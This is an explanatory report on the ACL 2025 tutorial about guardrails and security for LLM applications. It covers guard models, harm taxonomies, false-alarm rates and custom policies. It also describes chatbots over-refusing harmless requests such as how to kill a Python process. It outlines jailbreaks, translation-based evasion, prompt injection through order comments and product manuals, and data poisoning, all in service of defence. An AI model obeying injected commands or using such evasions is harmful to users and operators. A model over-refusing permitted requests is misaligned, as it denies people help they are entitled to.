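# The ACL 2025 tutorial on guardrails and security for LLM applications

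## What the tutorial covered and what it meant by a guardrail

"Guardrails and Security for LLMs: Safe, Secure, and Controllable Steering of LLM Applications" was a half-day tutorial on protecting products built with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It was held in Vienna on 27 July 2025, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Six of its ten authors worked at the chip company NVIDIA, some alongside university posts in Bucharest, Copenhagen and Stanford: Traian Rebedea, Leon Derczynski, Shaona Ghosh, Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Yejin Choi. The other four were Faeze Brahman of the Allen Institute for AI, Liwei Jiang and Yulia Tsvetkov of the University of Washington, and Bo Li of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. NVIDIA makes several of the tools the tutorial taught, including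 the toolkit NeMo Guardrails, so the presenters were partly describing their own work.

In the proceedings abstract for *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues (2025) said they wanted to go beyond single-prompt attacks and look at how to protect whole dialogue systems. A single-prompt attack is one message written to make a model misbehave. A working chatbot holds long conversations, looks things up and sometimes operates other software, and each of these gives an attacker another way to attack it.

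The tutorial's website, ACL's *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), has a 180-minute plan, marked as tentative:

| Topic | Minutes | Planned contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10 | Types of guardrail and their relation to security |
| Content moderation and safety | 30 | Lists of harms, models and datasets for detecting them, custom policies |
| LLM security | 30 | Assessment tools, automated attacks |
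| Alignment attacks | 25 | Poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, which instructions outrank which |
| Dialogue rails and security | 30 | Keeping a conversation on topic, attacks spread over several turns |
| Multilingual rails and security | 25 | Safety models for many languages |
| In-flight steering for safety | 25 | Changing a model's internal computation while it writes |
| Final recommendations | 5 | |

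The website also shows a provisional date of 7 July, which is wrong. The proceedings and the conference programme, ACL's *Tutorials* (2025), both give 27 July, and the programme lists the session from 14:00 to 17:30.

Six slide decks are online: an introduction, and one each on content safety, LLM security, alignment attacks, dialogue rails and inference-time steering. They record what the presenters showed, which may differ from what they said. The 25 minutes on multilingual rails have no deck of their own. Some of that material is in the content-safety deck, which covers two methods for moderating text in many languages, and the security deck shows how translating a harmful request into a less common language can get it past a model's defences. Five months later, *Beyond Guardrails* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2025) covered languages, images and tool-using agents in a half-day session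 at the IJCNLP-AACL conference in Mumbai.

### From a model to an application

An LLM first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions and to make it decline dangerous requests. Researchers call the second use safety alignment.

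An LLM application is the product a company builds around a finished model, with its prompts, data sources, tools and filters. The example in the content-safety deck, *LLM Safety*, is a customer-service chatbot that stores customer and product information, answers customers' questions and saves the conversations for administrators. The company running such a chatbot often hasn't trained the model, but it can always write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the user's messages. A sample prompt in ACL's *Dialogue Rails* (2025) has the model act as an assistant that helps a user book an eye exam and discuss vision care. Editing the prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning requires data, computing time and access to the model.

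### Three levels of intervention

In the introductory slides for ACL's 2025 tutorial *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, the presenters sorted safety measures into three levels: training, inference (when the trained model produces an answer) and post-inference. They cited a 2024 survey by Dong and colleagues, *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, for this division.

Suppose a user asks a bank's chatbot to write a phishing email. At the training level, the model's developer has already fine-tuned it to refuse such requests. At the inference level, the bank can influence the model as it answers. The simplest way, according to ACL's *Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025), is a system prompt that restates the model's safety obligations. A more intrusive way is to add a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal state in a chosen direction. At the post-inference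 level, a separate guard model classifies the finished email as unsafe, and the application withholds it.

"Post-inference" is a loose name for that last level, because the same guard model can also read the user's request before the main model responds, and a filter that masks personal data in an incoming message has to run at that point. The presenters used a finer division in *LLM Safety*, with four stages: pretraining data, fine-tuning, prompting, and outside checks on both inputs and outputs. They rated each stage on how heavily it influences the model and how easy and cheap it is to change. Presumably, the stages with more influence are harder and more expensive to change. Removing toxic text from the pretraining data affects everything the model learns, at some risk to its abilities, while a company can add an outside check to a model it has already bought.

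The slide decks used "guardrail" in different senses. *LLM Safety* used it for external checks, which the presenters compared to firewalls. ACL's *Dialogue Rails* defined dialogue rails as "a programmatic layer surrounding the LLM", but listed fine-tuning among the three ways to build them, even though fine-tuning changes the model itself. The narrower sense is more useful because it covers what an application's builder can control. In that sense, a guardrail is a mechanism that checks or steers what an LLM application takes in, does or says while it runs. This definition includes the inference and post-inference levels but excludes training.

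### Model and system, safety and security

The presenters made a similar distinction between model-level and system-level defences. Model-level defences change the model through better training data, refusal training, or training it to reason about safety rules before it answers. System-level defences work outside it and include content moderators, fact checkers, and detectors for copied text or leaked private data.

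The difference matters for research as well as engineering. A newly published attack on ChatGPT may stop working within days, which *LLM Security* (ACL 2025) attributes to changes in the software surrounding the model. In that case, a researcher who repeats the attack a week later is testing a different system, possibly with the same model inside. On the same slide, *LLM Security* warns that the extra layers introduce security weaknesses of their own. The content-safety deck leaves out this argument against system-level defence.

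A second distinction is where the harm comes from. *LLM Safety* defines LLM safety as dealing with harm from the model's own outputs and behaviour: toxic content, bias, leaked private data and invented facts. LLM security means protecting the system against outside threats. The presenters classed jailbreaks (rewordings that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse) and prompt injection (commands hidden in data) as security problems, along with the use of models to write phishing campaigns or malicious code.

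The presenters separated safety from security because the two groups of risk call for different safeguards. That is a sensible test, but the split only partly passes it. A successful jailbreak produces the toxic or dangerous text that the safety side is supposed to prevent, and the presenters listed content moderation and resistance to attacks as one job for the same guard models. The security slides also use a definition from ACL's special interest group on security that covers all "failure modes of LLMs in use", with or without an attacker. For any incident, safety is better understood as the question of what harm resulted, and security as the question of whether someone was trying to cause it.

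### Why put defences outside the model

The presenters first argued in *LLM Safety* that refusal training can be shallow. They described a naive method that collects unsafe requests from moderation datasets, pairs them with nearly identical refusals, and adds the pairs to the training data. A model trained this way may learn what harmful requests tend to look like without learning to recognise a harmful purpose. One symptom the presenters gave was "fake alignment", in which a model refuses a request in conversation but fails to apply its safety training when the same matter is posed as a multiple-choice question. Shallow training can also cause over-refusal. For example, a model that has linked the word "kill" with refusal may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

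This is a good reason to want a second check, but it does not show that the second check will be any better. A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned on examples of safe and unsafe text, and it can pick up surface patterns in the same way. However, a separate model may fail on different inputs than the main model does, and an operator can replace it without retraining the main model.

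The argument from retrieved facts is stronger. Many applications answer questions by searching a database or the web and giving the results to the model to use in its answer. The model may then state something that the results do not support, which the presenters called a grounding error. They distinguished this from a falsehood, which contradicts general knowledge whether or not the application retrieved anything. The presenters called grounding errors "unsolvable at alignment time" because developers cannot check an answer during training against a document that the application will retrieve only later. They proposed running a checker after retrieval to compare the answer with the retrieved text, using either a specialised model such as MiniCheck-7B or a general LLM acting as judge.

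"Unsolvable" goes a little too far, because training can teach a model to keep to its sources, which reduces grounding errors. But the argument does hold for verifying a particular answer, which training cannot do. The checker is also limited by the quality of the retrieval, as the presenters acknowledged. If the application fetches an outdated price list, an answer that repeats the old price will pass.

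The presenters' last argument returned to the customer-service chatbot and asked, for each of its parts, whether the company should trust the input. Order comments, product manuals and the free-text fields of purchase orders can all carry a prompt injection. Careless links between services can let an attacker insert commands into a database query, or let one customer see another's records. Most of these flaws need ordinary software security, such as access controls and input sanitization. Refusal training can't fix a database that returns the wrong customer's records, and a filter on the model's output would at best block them before the customer sees them. The example supports securing the whole system, with LLM guardrails as one part of it.

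### Biased images of chief executives

The presenters also thought guardrails were the wrong tool for addressing bias. If a user asks an image generator for a picture of a successful 45-year-old CEO and gets a white man, that might be bias, but the presenters were doubtful. If the user asks for ten images of successful middle-aged CEOs and all ten show white men, they would call it bias. "Bias is a distributional phenomenon," they wrote in *LLM Safety*, while a guardrail examines one response at a time. They thought a guardrail that intervened anyway would replace an implicit bias with an explicit one in the opposite direction. They recommended balancing the alignment data instead.

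If a fair image generator would show a man half the time, a single picture of a man is almost no evidence of a skew. A fair generator would produce ten men in a row only about once in a thousand tries (one half to the tenth power), so that result would be strong evidence of one.

The second half, that guardrails are therefore unsuitable, follows only if a guardrail has to judge each response alone and each response contains one image. The presenters' second prompt produces ten images in one response, so an output check could examine them together. A guardrail can also be designed to check many responses together. An operator could log a thousand answers to similar requests, count who appears in them, and raise an alarm when the shares drift from a set target. This monitor would measure the distribution that a filter on single responses misses. It counts as a system-level defence under the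 tutorial's definition because it runs outside the model while the application is in use.

Detecting a skew is easier than correcting it. Once a monitor finds one, the operator can retrain the model, as the presenters preferred, or alter individual requests so that the totals come out right, which they objected to. The monitor also needs a target to compare the answers with, and its result depends on that choice. If the target were a population of chief executives that is 90 per cent male, ten men in a row would occur about 35 per cent of the time and would be weak evidence of bias. But balancing the training data requires the same choice of target, so the charge of explicit bias does not count against guardrails in particular. The presenters were right about filters that read one answer at a time, but wrong to extend the point to guardrails in general, because a monitor that reads many answers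 can detect the bias even if correcting it requires retraining.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Two Anthropic products show how far a company can separate the protective layer from the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, "are the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work.

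According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, when the safeguards flag a query in most Claude applications, a less capable model answers in Fable's place. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 answers biology queries. Refusal training could not do this, since a model cannot pass a question to a weaker one unless the software around it allows it. Anthropic also keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so it can look for misuse across many exchanges as well as within one.

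The layer seems to reduce performance only slightly on work outside the restricted areas. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Within the restricted areas, the layer can hinder legitimate users. Anthropic had to revise the biology safeguards of the earlier Fable 5 to reduce false alarms, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for adjusted filters if the standard ones block their work.

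## How guard models moderate content

The slides in *LLM Safety* show the full prompt that an application sends to a guard model. It begins with the task, which is to check the conversation against the safety policy and rate the user's message and the assistant's response as safe or unsafe. It then gives a numbered list of harm categories, including violence (S1), weapons, drugs, self-harm and threats (S11). The conversation follows, which on the slide is a single request for a proposal for a drug-trafficking operation in Shanghai. The prompt ends with the required output format, a few lines of JSON that other software can read, containing a rating for each message and any categories violated.

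A correct answer would rate the user's message unsafe and list criminal planning and controlled substances. It would omit the response rating because the assistant hasn't replied yet. The application's code then reads the ratings and blocks the request or passes it on.

### Three labels for one exchange

Older moderation tools such as Google's Perspective API checked online comments for toxicity, and one label per comment was enough. An exchange with a chatbot needs separate labels for the prompt and the response. If a user asks for help with a trafficking plan and the assistant refuses, the prompt is harmful but the response is harmless. Training a guard model with a single "unsafe" label for the whole conversation would teach it to flag refusals.

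In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA measured how much it helps to train a guard model with separate labels for responses. Their annotators had labelled whole conversations, so for each unsafe one the researchers had three LLMs vote on whether the response was harmful too. A model trained without those votes had an F1 score of 51 on responses in an outside test, compared with above 75 when the votes were included. F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags), so a low value of either lowers the score.

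A guard model needs a separate refusal label because a harm label cannot distinguish a useful answer from an over-refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a running program. One chatbot gives the command, while another says it can't provide instructions for acts of violence, and both responses are harmless. Rao and colleagues also tested inferring refusals from harm labels by counting every harmless response as a refusal. Meta's Llama Guard 2 scored 64.1 with this method, against 92.8 for their own model, WildGuard, which had learned to detect refusals as a separate task. An application seldom needs the refusal label to block anything, but its developer needs it to measure how often the chatbot refuses people for no reason.

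### Harm categories without a standard

Guard models also differ in the categories they check. The presenters showed the lists behind Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis 2.0 and complained that there were too many taxonomies and no standard one. To explain why, they cited *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which reviewed, line by line, eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The paper extracted 314 separate risks and grouped them into 45 classes, then grouped those into 16 broader classes and finally into four.

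The documents differ because their writers had different purposes. Companies write for the laws where they operate, while governments name broad social concerns and often leave out specifics such as the promotion of self-harm. Rules on the same subject also differ. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified professional's review, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession and also named accounting. Some categories are political. The researchers considered it censorship when Chinese regulators pressured companies over risks such as "subverting state power".

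A list of 314 risks is too long to be practical for a chatbot. The presenters' rule for shortening it was to keep two risks separate only if they call for different mitigation. For example, self-harm should have its own category if the application refers users to a crisis line, but there is no need to divide violence by type of weapon if every case gets the same refusal.

A category can be worth keeping because it helps the model recognise a harm, even if the application treats that harm like any other. The rule overlooks this because it suits only the operator's response. When Ghosh and colleagues added nine finer categories to their 12 core ones, average F1 on the safe-or-unsafe decision rose from 78.7 to 80.3. They attributed the gain to risks in the test data, such as phishing and malware, that the core categories didn't cover. There was still no standard list in May 2026, when *Triaging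 Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that safety datasets used inconsistent taxonomies.

### WildGuard and Aegis 2.0

The presenters compared two open guard models in detail. Several of them had helped to write the papers behind one or the other.

| | WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main developer | Allen Institute for AI | NVIDIA |
| Base model | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
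| Dataset | About 92,000 examples | 34,248 examples |
| Source of data | Mostly synthetic; GPT-4 generated 85% of the training part | Prompts from existing datasets, responses from openly available models |
| Commercial use | Restricted, because of the GPT-4 text | Permitted |
| Labels | Prompt harm, response harm, refusal | Prompt harm, response harm, harm category |

The choice between WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 depends partly on the licence and partly on the last row of the table. WildGuard can measure over-refusal, while Aegis 2.0 can identify the category, so an application can tell a user why it blocked a message.

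WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 were close in accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues reported an average F1 of 82.8 for WildGuard and 80.8 for Aegis 2.0, their own model, but three of the four scores in each average came from tests close to WildGuard's training data. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Aegis 2.0 scored 77.0 and WildGuard scored 72.1. The two projects aren't fully independent. WildGuard's licence kept Ghosh and colleagues from using its labels directly, so they chose their three voting LLMs partly by how well the votes agreed with WildGuard's labels.

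### What a filter did to jailbreaks

Rao and colleagues also tested guard models as filters for a chatbot. They sent 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all worded like jailbreaks, to Tulu-2, a small chatbot model that complied with most jailbreaks. Whenever a filter flagged the prompt or the response, a polite refusal replaced the answer. GPT-4 then judged whether the user got what they asked for.

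| Filter | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

The two versions of Aegis-Guard, NVIDIA's model from before Aegis 2.0, show the usual trade-off, since the defensive one stopped more attacks but refused more than four times as many harmless prompts. WildGuard did better on both measures, and it worked about as well as giving the model extra safety training. A version of Tulu-2 with that training had an attack success rate of 2.3% without a filter and 0.7% with WildGuard, so the two defences caught partly different attacks.

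WildGuard had an advantage in this experiment because the test prompts came from WildTeaming, a method of generating jailbreaks that had also supplied part of WildGuard's training data. The experiment measured how well a filter recognises familiar kinds of attack. Because the prompts were fixed in advance, it did not test the harder problem of an attacker who can keep rewording a request until it passes.

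These results are from 2024, and newer open models have since appeared. For prompts, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) ranks its makers' own HaloGuard 1.0 first among the open guards compared, with an average F1 of 92.1 over seven tests. No model clearly leads for responses. In the same comparison, WildGuard averaged 81.4 over six English tests, slightly ahead of two much newer models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (80.9) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 (80.2). *RealGuard* (2026), which uses five tests and gives more weight to the larger ones, reports 81.4 for Roblox Guard, 81.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, 77.9 for WildGuard and 64.4 for Llama Guard 4. Differences of a point or two between such comparisons mostly reflect the choice of tests.

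### Why most alarms can be false

All of these scores come from test sets in which harmful items are common. In an ordinary application they are rare, and this changes what an alarm means. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

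- true alarms: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- false alarms: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- share of alarms that are right: 950 / (950 + 9,990), or about 9%

If the application blocks everything the filter flags, it blocks more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one. The filter's F1 score is 16, but it would be 97 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than its size suggests, and small tests estimate it imprecisely. WildGuard's 0.4% rate in the jailbreak experiment came from one refusal in 250 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%. In the example above, about half the alarms would be correct at a rate of 0.1%, but fewer than one in twenty would be at 2%.

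Published false-alarm rates are often above the 1% assumed here. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports false alarms on 0.1%, 3% and 6% of items in three collections of ordinary questions about images and documents. A single score can also hide the balance between false alarms and missed harmful content. In one test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2% of harmless items and missed 43% of harmful ones, while Nemotron 3.5 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 10%. Their combined F1 scores were 61 and 60. In a more extreme case from *Omni-UBench* (2026), a small general-purpose model scored 80.3 for safety, largely because it flagged so many harmless requests, but 34.5 for usefulness.

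A second check can reduce false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, then has a slower model review it. If a second check in the example dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, almost half of the remaining alarms would be right. However, it would let through about 50 harmful prompts in addition to the 50 that the first filter missed.

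The presenters recommended balancing safe and unsafe examples in the training data and writing harmless counterparts to harmful prompts by changing as few words as possible, so that a model can't rely on words like "kill" to identify harmful prompts.

### When the customer writes the policy

A prompt can be harmful under one company's rules and harmless under another's. The presenters gave the example of a game studio whose policy allows slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies in fight scenes, but not severed limbs. It also allows hatred of a nationality where the story involves a war, but not hatred based on religion, ethnicity, colour, race or sex. The default policy in the slides forbids slurs and hatred based on national origin, so a soldier's insult to the enemy country is unsafe under that policy but acceptable under the studio's.

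A guard model can't adapt to different policies simply by being more lenient, because some are stricter than the default. A children's publisher in the Arab world, another of the presenters' examples, bans references to pork and to visiting a bar, which a default policy would allow. Policies can also be ambiguous. Many insults to a nationality are also insults to an ethnic group, and the studio's rule doesn't specify which part applies.

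"Custom safety remains an open problem," the presenters wrote. They expected the best general LLM, acting as judge, to give the best results, so small specialised models had room to improve. A company can fine-tune its own model, but collecting and labelling the data is expensive, especially for a start-up. The guard model must also stop applying the boundaries it learned from the default policy. Only an administrator should be able to change the rules, so the model must recognise user messages disguised as system instructions. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), the source of the presenters' test for custom policies, also recommends that only authorised users change the policy, through a review process.

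Many guard models cannot apply a new policy. In the comparison in *TRACE* (2026), WildGuard and Qwen3Guard don't support user-defined categories, while gpt-oss-safeguard and one of NVIDIA's models do.

### Guard models that reason first

The presenters' own approach was a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained one by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. They gave the safety policy, a conversation and its correct labels to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and asked it to explain why the labels were right. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce the explanation followed by the labels.

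With this method, DeepSeek-R1 often justified a verdict by citing the "ground truth" labels. Models trained on these explanations began to refer to ground truth labels that nobody had given them, and became indecisive. Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 explanations by hand, then built filters to remove leaked labels, repetition and rambling. Apparently because of this problem, an example prompt for the product that followed, in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, includes an instruction not to mention ground truth labels.

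For a second round of training, the researchers had the model judge each training example four times. It got 85% of them right every time. The researchers treated examples with two or three correct answers as difficult and trained the model on them again, which improved results on standard tests by about 0.5%. The presenters dismissed examples that the model always got wrong as labelling errors. Some surely were, but this rule would also discard any harmful prompts that the model consistently fails to recognise, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

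Reasoning helped most with unfamiliar policies:

| Model | Standard tests (F1) | Custom policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.2 | 68.8 |
| Same base model and data, no reasoning | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |

The presenters reported a gain of 3 to 4% on custom policies. Nearly all of it came from one of the two benchmarks, CoSA, which includes cases such as slurs in games. The gain was half a point on the other benchmark, whose policies overlap more with the training categories.

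The presenters also taught that longer reasoning doesn't improve safety classification, unlike in mathematics or coding. The table supports this for standard tests, where one sentence of reasoning did as well as an average of 15. It is wrong for custom policies, where the shorter reasoning lost most of the gain. An operator with its own policy therefore has to accept slower checks to get better accuracy. Each check took 171% longer than WildGuard's 0.019 seconds with full reasoning, and 35% longer with one sentence.

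Three months after the tutorial, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a developer's policy each time they run, so the developer can revise the rules by editing text. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Both models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's internal test, which required a model to apply several policies at once without a mistake, but gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on a public test of chatbot queries. The internal result counts against the presenters' expectation that the best general LLM would make the best judge. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than reasoning from a policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its recent launches,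 as much as 16% of total compute went to safety reasoning.

NVIDIA's results with reasoning since then are mixed. Its November 2025 model, trained on one-sentence explanations, scored 86.8 with reasoning and 85.7 without it on custom policies. With Nemotron 3.5, released in June 2026, reasoning raised the score on a game-development policy from 72 to 83 but lowered it on a film-production policy from 86 to 73. A studio would need to test its own policy to know whether to turn reasoning on.

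Some judgements need facts that are in neither the policy nor the conversation. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a trial of guardrails on advice for refugees and asylum seekers, where a response may name a charity that doesn't exist or a law that no longer applies. At a conference in June 2026, 35 participants compared LLM judges with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time. This is only weak evidence that search doesn't help, since one judge, GPT-5 Nano, rarely used it, and two judges can agree and both be wrong. In one case, a search exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed, and the verdict dropped from a pass to borderline.

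### Other languages

The same project found that guardrails scored identical policies differently in English and Farsi. Most of the work described so far used English data. For other languages, the presenters suggested PolyGuard, whose developers machine-translated WildGuard's dataset into 17 languages. The presenters expected it to do better than an English-only model, but warned about idioms. A literal translation of "break a leg" turns a good-luck wish into a threat, which gives the guard model a misleading training example. Their other suggestion, OmniGuard, avoids translation by training a small classifier on the main model's internal representation of a text. It works only if that model already represents the same meaning similarly across languages, and an operator can't use it with a closed model.

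Later models cover more languages but don't fully solve the problem. Qwen3Guard, released in October 2025, was tested in English, Chinese and many other languages. Its strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, while its loose mode allows it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims the best results on eight of 14 English benchmarks. Nemotron 3.5 supports 12 languages, but its human-written training prompts were all in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate for the other languages. It scored 80 on prompts and 75 on responses in PolyGuard's test.

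### Models that wait for their filters

The tutorial presented filters mainly as something a company adds to a model it already uses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

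## How the tutorial defined and tested LLM security

ACL's *LLM Security* defines its subject as "the investigation of the failure modes of LLMs in use", along with the conditions that cause those failures and the ways to reduce them. The definition comes from SIGSEC, the association's special interest group on security, whose president, Leon Derczynski, was one of the tutorial's presenters. According to *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), the group grew out of a July 2023 proposal. Its first workshop was held in Vienna on 1 August 2025, five days after the tutorial.

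This definition is broader than the usual one in computer security, where an attack has to damage confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay reliable) or availability (systems keep running). A chatbot that writes hate speech on request may leave all three intact. For this reason, Harang (2024) called jailbreaking "still not a security issue" in *Practical LLM Security*, a slide deck for the Black Hat security conference. SIGSEC's definition includes jailbreaking because it makes a deployed system behave in ways people don't expect it to.

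Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) narrow the disagreement in *garak*, the paper behind NVIDIA's testing tool of the same name, by arguing that a failure exists only relative to a policy. On this view, toxic text from a model that nobody has set rules for is undesirable but not a security problem. That seems right, and it means a company has to decide what its chatbot must not do before any test can find a failure.

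### How attacks differ from ordinary exploits

Researchers report an attack success rate for LLMs because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on each try. For most attacks, the rate is neither 0% nor 100%, whereas a working exploit against ordinary software tends to work every time.

An attack with a low success rate is still likely to work if someone repeats it enough times. If an attack works on 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries only five times has a 77% chance of seeing no success, and could easily report that the attack doesn't work.

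Success also depends on what the attacker asks for. An intruder who can insert code into ordinary software can usually run any code they like. With an LLM, the same attack may fail when the request is for hate speech but work for another request, so a success rate describes the attack and the request together. Averages hide much of this variation. Krishna, Galinkin and Rastogi, in *Proceedings of the First Workshop on LLM Security (LLMSEC)* (edited by Derczynski, Novikova and Chen, 2025), compared models that reason before answering with similar models that don't. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. Yet the reasoning models did as much as 32 percentage points worse on one kind of attack and about 30 points better on another.

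The deployed system can also change while its model stays the same. For a repeatable experiment, the presenters thought that running an openly downloadable model with a standard software library was close enough to testing the model alone. Derczynski and colleagues ran into the difference between model and system when they tested models from the AI company Cohere. They couldn't get full results because the company's online service rejected their test prompts as too toxic.

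### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning

The presenters defined a jailbreak as a modified version, P′, of a harmful request, P, where a protected model refuses P but gives the harmful answer to P′. If the model would have answered P anyway, P′ hasn't bypassed any protection, and a test that omits P will wrongly count its answer to P′ as a successful attack.

| | Where it enters | When | What goes wrong |
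|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | The user's message | In use | The model answers something it should refuse |
| Jailbreak | The user's message, reworded or restructured | In use | The model answers a request it would refuse in plain form |
| Prompt injection | Data the application reads, such as a web page | In use | The model obeys someone with no authority to instruct it |
| Data poisoning | The training data | Before release | The model learns a behaviour its developer didn't intend |

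Authors use these terms differently. Derczynski and colleagues also call it "direct" prompt injection when users type commands meant to override the developer's. Limiting the term to commands hidden in data makes it clearer who is harmed, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the harmful answer, while the victim of an injection may be an ordinary user who asked for a summary of a document.

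The presenters sorted jailbreaks in several ways that affect the defence. Token-level attacks manipulate the small units of text that a model processes, and mostly require access to the model's weights (its parameters). The result is usually gibberish, which filters catch easily. Prompt-level attacks use readable language and require only the ability to send messages. They are hard to filter because they resemble normal requests. Keeping the weights private therefore helps mainly against token-level attacks, which filters could stop anyway. Even that protection is incomplete, because attacks developed on one model often work on others.

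An attack may also take one message or a whole conversation. The presenters concluded that multi-turn attacks were the most successful and were difficult to detect. People can write attacks by hand or generate them with software. Human testers are good at inventing new approaches but expensive to hire and train. Automated methods are cheap to run in bulk, but it is hard to make their attacks as varied as the ones people invent.

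### Which inputs the chatbot can trust

The customer-service chatbot in the content-safety slides is a hard case because it mixes text from people with very different levels of authority. For each input, the company needs to know who can write it and what effects it should be allowed to have.

| Input | Who can write to it | What it should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's developers | Give instructions |
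| Customer's message | Anyone | Make requests about that customer's own account |
| Product manual | The company and its suppliers | Supply facts |
| Order comment | Any customer | Record what the customer wrote |

The manual is the most awkward of these because the company trusts it and the chatbot is useless without it, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. A sentence slipped into a supplier's file can therefore pass for a command. The model should not follow instructions in a document just because the company trusts its facts. Filters help only partly. In the workshop proceedings, Kholkar and Ahuja report that existing prompt-injection detectors missed many attacks and raised too many false alarms when the tests reflected an application's context.

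How much damage an injection does depends largely on parts of the system outside the model. For example, if an order comment tells the chatbot to look up other customers' addresses and the model obeys, the search returns nothing when the chatbot can read only the logged-in customer's records, but causes a data breach when it can read the whole database. Similarly, if an administrator's web page for viewing saved conversations treats the chatbot's replies as code, it could run a script that an attacker got the model to write. garak's *What is LLM security?* also covers the software that runs the model, such as PyTorch, which can have its own security holes.

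The company should also test for failures that happen without an attacker. In the same proceedings, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and reputational damage was the most common harm to the companies. This supports SIGSEC's choice of a broad definition, at least for businesses, since a chatbot that invents a returns policy can cost a company money without being attacked.

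### Ranking instructions

A model could ignore the command in the order comment if it ranked instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to do this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). In their scheme, the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from documents and tools. An eye clinic's chatbot would then keep to eye care even if a user told it to forget its instructions.

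In *LLM Alignment and Misalignment*, the presenters said that models failed to override a user's instruction when it contradicted the system's. They cited *IHEval*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues with 3,538 examples in nine tasks, some with instructions that agree and some with instructions that conflict. Every model tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

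Some commercial models were already better. In August 2025, a month after the tutorial, OpenAI published tests of its own and Anthropic's models. Anthropic's Claude 4 models did best on conflicts between system and user messages, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. When a model ranks these messages better, fewer injections succeed, but some still do, so the chatbot's operator still needs the limits on database access.

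### Discovery and benchmarking

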